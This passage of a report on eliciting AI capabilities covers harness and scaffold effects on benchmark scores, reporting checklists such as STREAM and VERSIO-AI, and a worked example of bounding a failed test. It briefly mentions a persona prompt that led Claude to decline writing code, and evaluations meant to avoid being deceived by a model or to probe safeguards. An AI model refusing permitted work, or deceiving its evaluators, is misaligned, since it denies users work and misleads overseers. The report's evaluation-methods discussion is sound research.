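ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure because every company's models get the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should need no more than that. The Provider Adapter instead tests how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

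Confusing the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so the improvement was still very large, but about 55 points instead of 92.

The 99.9% result is more informative for an evaluator who wants to know whether Astra's weights can support near-perfect play. The Standard harness is reasonable if the test is also meant to measure how well the model decides what to remember, but then the lower score doesn't show whether the model failed at note-taking or at learning the games.

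### Comparisons where the scaffold mattered less

In February 2026, METR compared its own general scaffolds with two commercial programming scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had also measured GPT-5 in Triframe, where several copies of the model suggest and rate actions and the scaffold carries out the best one. A METR researcher then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

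The commercial scaffolds did not extend the models' time horizons. The researcher resampled the data many times to allow for chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Companies design these products mainly for people who check the work as it happens, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might have done better, though the researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

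In a 2026 conference paper, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two recent models in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, though. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, the models would probably have solved fewer tasks in the harness that used the most tokens.

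Scaffolds made a larger difference in a third comparison. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model was tested with three scaffolds. One was ReAct, another had separate planning, acting and reviewing roles, and the third wrote a plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the separate roles. The Opus figures exclude runs affected by a software fault. When those runs are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points.

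Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of the three models.

ReAct had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, and with Opus those two beat it by nearly the same margin. Much of the 28-point gap may therefore come from the tools rather than from planning or review. Starace also switched off reasoning in every model, and a scaffold's planning step may help less when a model can plan in its own reasoning. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are better evidence that a scaffold's structure affects scores. With the same tools, it scored 86% on the harder questions when it planned first and 75% with the three roles.

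### Which gaps have shrunk

Post-training has probably closed most of the gap that came from models not knowing how to act as assistants or agents. GPT-4's rise from 5% to 30% is the clearest measurement of this, and it happened before any outside evaluator worked on the scaffold. Models that reason by default also rarely need to be asked for written reasoning. Evaluators who test current models in their normal configuration get both improvements without extra work.

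The evidence on wording is weaker, and tests of prompt format on the newest models are missing. A special phrase is now unlikely to bring out a whole ability in a chat model, but small changes to the prompt can still affect individual answers.

Scaffolds still matter a lot when they remove something the model relies on, such as its earlier reasoning. Replacing one competent programming scaffold with another usually changes the score much less. This may be why METR found little to gain in 2026 while ARC Prize found a difference of dozens of points. Failure in a generic harness is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do if its developer trained it to work with a different kind of memory, even if the model follows instructions well.

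The elicitation gap is also likely to be smaller for tasks that resemble a model's training. Developers can automatically reward a model for correct mathematics or working code, but they have no such check for running a small business over several months. A small gap in programming is therefore limited evidence that the gap is small in messier work.

### Testing old and new models with equal effort

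Evaluators rarely give all models the same effort. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adjusting scaffolds for two models in its main time-horizon study and less on the others. Differences between such results reflect both the models and how much work evaluators put into each one.

A fairer test would give several generations of models the same new tasks. Each model would first run in its developer's normal configuration. Separate teams with equal time, computing power and access would then try to improve each model's results on a development set, and would take the final score on a test set. The difference between a model's two scores would measure how much improvement this amount of effort can find.

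Comparing the gaps in percentage points could be misleading. Suppose elicitation raises an old model from 30% to 50% and a new one from 85% to 93%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8 because the new model had less room to improve, but in both cases elicitation multiplied the odds of success by about 2.3. The test would need tasks hard enough that the newest model fails about half of them by default, as well as easier ones for the older models.

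If the increase in odds shrank with each generation on tasks of comparable difficulty, that would be good evidence that developers are bringing out a larger share of their models' abilities before release. If the increase stayed the same while default scores rose, the newer models would be more capable, but that share would not have grown.

The researchers could also run the old models twice, once with the methods available when they were released and once with today's. The difference would show how much evaluators missed at the time, and so how well a claim that a new model cannot do something is likely to hold up as methods improve over the next few years.

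## What evaluators should report about elicitation

Two evaluators can give the same model the same tasks and honestly report scores of 20% and 60% because only one switched on reasoning. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell what caused the difference or whether another setup would do better. Readers need to know how the evaluators tried to get good performance from a model in order to judge a claim that it failed.

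### How academic papers describe their tests

Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often researchers supply this information. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT". They found 112,303 records and included the 18,574 in which researchers had tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. A DeepSeek model sorted the papers based on their titles and abstracts, and two people coded a sample for comparison.

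They also measured how far each paper was behind the best model of its time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This index combines results from many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. The distance is

$$\text{gap} = \text{ECI}(\text{best model available at the time}) - \text{ECI}(\text{best model in the paper}).$$

The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

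The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that undated tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap falls to 3.8 points if the assumed delay is a year, and rises to 14.8 if there is no delay. Among the 746 papers in the analysis that gave a date, the median was 3.5. A positive median was almost guaranteed, since researchers can hardly test a model that is better than the best one available.

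The results on missing settings don't depend on these assumptions. They come from the quarter of the papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve.

| Information | Share of full texts that give it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that can reason | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Tool use, for models that can use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies to the model | 1.2% |

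The last figure rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from 2026, so reporting has improved but is still poor.

Many abstracts also draw conclusions broader than the test. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make a claim about "AI" or language models as a class (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). They imagine a clinical study in which researchers test GPT-4o mini with a plain prompt, no reasoning and no tools, and conclude that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who read only the abstract could not tell how little the researchers had tried.

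The audit found no good evidence that researchers who report failures tend to use weaker models, because the gap was about the same for papers with negative and positive conclusions. It also doesn't show that any particular conclusion is wrong. A better model with reasoning switched on might have failed the same test, and only a new test could show whether it would.

### Why the compounded losses are only an illustration

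Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how several shortcomings might add up. They start with a score of 80.8% by Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. They then apply nine downgrades, including no reasoning, a cheaper model, a simpler scaffold and no tools. Each downgrade leaves a fraction $g_k$ of the previous score, and the fractions multiply to

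$$G = \prod_{k=1}^{9} g_k \approx 0.12,$$

which reduces 80.8% to 9.9%.

The 9.9% score is an estimate, because nobody ran a model in that final configuration. Only three of the nine fractions come from direct comparisons on this benchmark, and each of those comparisons also changes the model. For example, the reasoning step goes from Claude Opus 4.6 to the older Claude Opus 4, so some of the loss may come from the older model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the other six fractions from the closest comparisons they could find.

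Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the losses are independent. Suppose that removing a model's tools halves a score of 80%, and that removing its scaffold does the same. Multiplication predicts a score of 20% with both removed. But if the scaffold only runs the tools, removing both leaves a score of 40%. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge these problems. The arithmetic still shows why small losses matter, since nine independent losses of 10% each would leave only 39% of the original score.

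### The VERSIO-AI checklist

To improve reporting, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items called VERSIO-AI.

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Identity of the model | 1. Exact version, as the provider names it<br>2. Provider and method of access<br>3. Dates of access or testing |
| Choice and comparison | 4. The model's tier within its family, and why the researchers chose it<br>5. Whether the claim concerns the best models, models in ordinary use or one tier<br>6. What the researchers compared the model with, if anything |
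| Configuration | 7. Whether reasoning was on<br>8. Reasoning effort or budget<br>9. Tools and retrieval of documents<br>10. Scaffold and number of turns<br>11. Prompting strategy |
| Interpretation | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs per question<br>13. Whether the conclusion fits the evidence, with suitable caveats |

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject any paper that fails item 1, 5 or 7 of their checklist, and estimate that these three items need only about two sentences. Item 5 is the least familiar. Researchers who test a small, cheap model and draw conclusions about the best models would fail it even if they listed every setting. The checklist is still a proposal, and its separate specification bases rejection on items 1 and 3 instead. They have not yet reconciled the two rules.

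VERSIO-AI would make it much easier to see what the researchers tested. It is less helpful for judging how hard they tried, because none of the 13 titles mentions staff time, abandoned methods or a review of the failures.

### PREP-Eval, STREAM and the EU code

Researchers can fill in a checklist after they have seen the results, but the protocol that Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose in *PREP-Eval* starts before the test. Evaluators decide on the goals, design and plan, register the plan, and then run the test. They may change the plan if they document and justify each change. Carro and colleagues borrow the idea from medicine, where regulators in most countries require researchers to register the plan of a clinical trial in advance. They designed the protocol for many kinds of evaluator, but think it is particularly useful for small and medium-sized teams.

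Registration helps guard against picking the luckiest of many prompts, because readers can see whether the evaluators planned to try twenty or kept going until one worked. But evaluators can't plan all elicitation in advance, because they discover many faults only by reading transcripts. They could instead register how much time they will spend, which tasks they will keep for the final test and their rule for when to stop.

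STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. Three of them concern elicitation:

- which versions of the model the evaluators tested, and how they differ from the released version
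- which safeguards were active, and how hard the evaluators tried to get round them
- which prompts, sampling methods, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning they used

To get full credit on the last of these, evaluators must also describe how they designed the prompts and give the sampling settings and the limits on time or tokens. McCaslin and colleagues include a sample answer in which six researchers work on elicitation for eight weeks and specialists in adversarial prompting spend another 120 hours on it. The prompts in this example tell the model to be a senior research scientist, so a reader would know about the persona. The criterion does not require evaluators to report staff hours, so they could get full credit without doing so.

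Under another STREAM criterion, evaluators state in advance, if possible, which scores would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. In STREAM's example, a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test rules out expert-level help with laboratory problems, because people with only an undergraduate science degree score 60%.

STREAM sets a standard for reporting, so a company could meet it after very weak elicitation if it described that elicitation fully. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a standard for the elicitation itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimise the risk that evaluators underestimate the model or are deceived by it, and must match both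 the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects customers to use it. Such methods include better prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and more computing power during the test.

The duty applies only to the most advanced models, those with what the EU calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out such a risk. That seems reasonable for a small model that falls far short on an easy test. The code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later.

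The "state of the art" changes over time, and a company could claim to meet it without showing how. An outsider could check the claim only if the company also reported the kind of detail that STREAM covers.

### What system cards have disclosed

Developers usually publish their safety tests in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared STREAM with three of these documents from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three because they were among the most detailed at the time. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they sent their judgments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

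None of the three documents gave full details of elicitation for any test, and none gave concrete conditions under which the company would have had to withdraw its conclusions. The companies wrote the documents before STREAM existed, so they can't be blamed for missing its exact requirements. But readers often couldn't have told whether a low score came from the model or from weak elicitation.

A missing detail, such as the answer format, can change the conclusion. When OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on laboratory troubleshooting questions that each had one correct option, both scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit research organisation that made the test, later used a harder format in which the models had to pick every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The first version may have been too easy to show o3's improvement.

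These three documents cover older models, so they don't show what developers disclose about newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Readers can apply the three STREAM criteria on elicitation equally well to a recent card. If the company discloses only that it used "custom scaffolding" or "extensive elicitation", readers still can't judge how much a failure proves about what the model can do.

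### A minimum report

A useful report lets readers decide whether a failure came from the model, its persona, the configuration or the scoring. It must first give the exact model version and the test dates. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, 1,897 papers in the main analysis identified their best model only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models.

Readers also need the full prompt, including the system prompt and any persona. In the experiment by Salomon and colleagues, a librarian's biography in the system prompt made Claude decline to write code. An evaluator could truthfully have described that prompt as "zero-shot" and left out the main reason for the low score. If the provider adds a hidden system prompt, the evaluator should say so.

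Some prompts are too dangerous to publish because they contain details about weapons or ways round a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company give such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the public report. The public version can still include the number and type of methods and the hours spent on them. Readers must then trust the independent body, but that is better than relying only on the company.

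Evaluators should report the settings, tools and scaffold because any of them can limit a model's performance, as the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 showed. A company that considers its scaffold a trade secret can usually still disclose which tools the model had, how many steps and tokens it could use and whether it kept its earlier reasoning, without publishing the code. An independent body can check the rest under the same arrangement as for dangerous prompts.

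Evaluators should report the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and how they chose among the attempts. In STREAM's example answer, the evaluators generate five replies to each question and use the answer key to keep the one with the highest score. An ordinary user doesn't have the answer key and may pick a wrong reply, so the score shows what the model can produce in five attempts but not what the user would get.

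Evaluators should also list the methods they abandoned, as UK AISI asks its own researchers to do. Readers can then see which kinds of method nobody tried. If evaluators also report the staff time, expertise and computing power they used, readers can compare their effort with that of a likely user or attacker.

Reporting all this takes much less time than the elicitation itself. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their examples, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Trying more methods and reading transcripts takes longer, but the minimum report doesn't require much of either. "One prompt, two hours, no review of failures" is a complete and honest entry, although it supports only a narrow conclusion.

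The report should also state the evaluators' level of access and include a review of the failures, sorted for instance into METR's three types.

Finally, the report should give both the default score, which is closer to what most users get, and the best score. Publishing both helps answer the objection that unequal effort makes comparisons unfair. Suppose one model scores 40% in a common configuration and 55% after 80 hours of elicitation, while another scores 45% and then 48% after only 5 hours. The second model leads in the common configuration, but the first has the higher best score. If the report lists the hours next to the scores, readers can see that the second model might have gained more from equal effort. The common configuration isn't entirely neutral either, since its prompt format may suit one model better than the other.

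Changing one thing at a time also helps. In another STREAM example, an imaginary model scores 47.3% in the standard configuration, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and then 63.7% with higher limits and the best of five replies. Because the last step changes both the limits and the sampling, the results don't show which of them produced the extra 11 points.

### From "cannot" to a bounded statement

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a cheap chat model, Heron 3 Small, can write its nurses' work schedules. Someone tries it, gets a schedule that breaks the rules and concludes that the model cannot do the task. The hospital then hires two engineers to test it properly. The hospital, the model and all the numbers in this example are invented.

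| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model write a four-week schedule for 40 nurses that satisfies all 25 of the hospital's rules? Before the test, the hospital set 50% as the lowest useful success rate. |
| Model and dates | Heron 3 Small, version of 14 August 2026; tests from 7 to 18 September 2026 |
| Access | The company's public interface, with prompts and replies only; no fine-tuning, activations or token probabilities |
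| Prompts | Default: the staff list, the rules and a one-line request. Best: the same, plus a 300-word system prompt telling the model to write a program that checks and repairs the schedule. Neither assigns a persona. Full texts in an appendix. |
| Settings | Default: medium reasoning effort, temperature 1, up to 20,000 tokens per attempt. Best: high reasoning effort, temperature 1, up to 60,000 tokens. |
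| Tools and scaffold | Default: none. Best: a Python interpreter in a loop of up to 30 steps, with the code in an appendix. |
| Samples | 40 schedules for development and 60 new ones for the final test, with five attempts at each. Success means that at least one attempt passes an automatic check, which the hospital can also run. |
| Abandoned methods | 13 other system prompts, four of them with an expert persona; solved examples; a separate planning step; a second copy of the model as reviewer. None did better on the development schedules. |
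| Staff | Two engineers experienced in building agents, 90 hours in all; a nurse manager, 6 hours |
| Compute | 45 million tokens, including 15 million in the final test |
| Failure review | The engineers read all 293 failed attempts in the best configuration. In 11, the model ran out of tokens or stopped to ask a question. They repaired these faults and ran the 11 attempts again, and all failed. They know of no easy change that would raise the score a lot. |
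| Scores | Default: 0 of 60 schedules. Best: 3 of 60 schedules, from 7 successful attempts out of 300. |

To say how high the true success rate of the best configuration might be, the engineers find the rate $p$ at which three or fewer successes would happen only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{3} \binom{60}{i} p^i (1-p)^{60-i} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.124.$$

They use the 60 schedules in this calculation and not the 300 attempts, because five attempts at the same schedule are not five independent pieces of evidence about new schedules. They can now replace "the model cannot do this task" with a statement that has limits:

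> In September 2026, Heron 3 Small solved none of 60 new schedules in its default configuration. It solved 3 of 60, with five attempts at each, in the best configuration that two experienced engineers found in 90 hours without fine-tuning. We are 95% confident that this configuration would solve fewer than 13% of similar schedules, which is below the 50% the hospital needs.

The original claim was false, since the model solved three schedules. But the model is of little use to this hospital in either configuration. By the same kind of calculation, the default configuration would probably solve fewer than 5% of similar schedules.

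The reader can't be sure that the engineers' work improved the model's performance. The two configurations gave different results on only three schedules, and the new one did better on all three. If the configurations were equally good, all three differences would still favor the same configuration 25% of the time.

Whether some other prompt or scaffold could reach 50% is a matter of probability. Suppose the reader thought this 50% likely before the test, and believes that 90 hours of skilled work would have found such a setup 80% of the time if it existed. The failure then lowers the probability to

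$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17\%.$$

Another reader might think 90 hours would have been enough only 40% of the time, and would estimate 37.5%. The report can't settle this disagreement, but it gives both readers the facts they need to make an estimate.

The results don't support a conclusion about a fine-tuned version of Heron 3 Small, a larger model or "AI" in general. The decision they support depends on the task. If the task had been planning a cyberattack, 3 successes in 60 would have been a reason for concern, because an attacker may need only one.

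Another team might later find a prompt that gets the model to solve 60% of the schedules. The engineers' statement would still be true, because it describes what they found with a stated amount of effort. But the hospital would have learned that 90 hours of this kind of work can miss a large improvement, and should put less weight on a similar failure next time.
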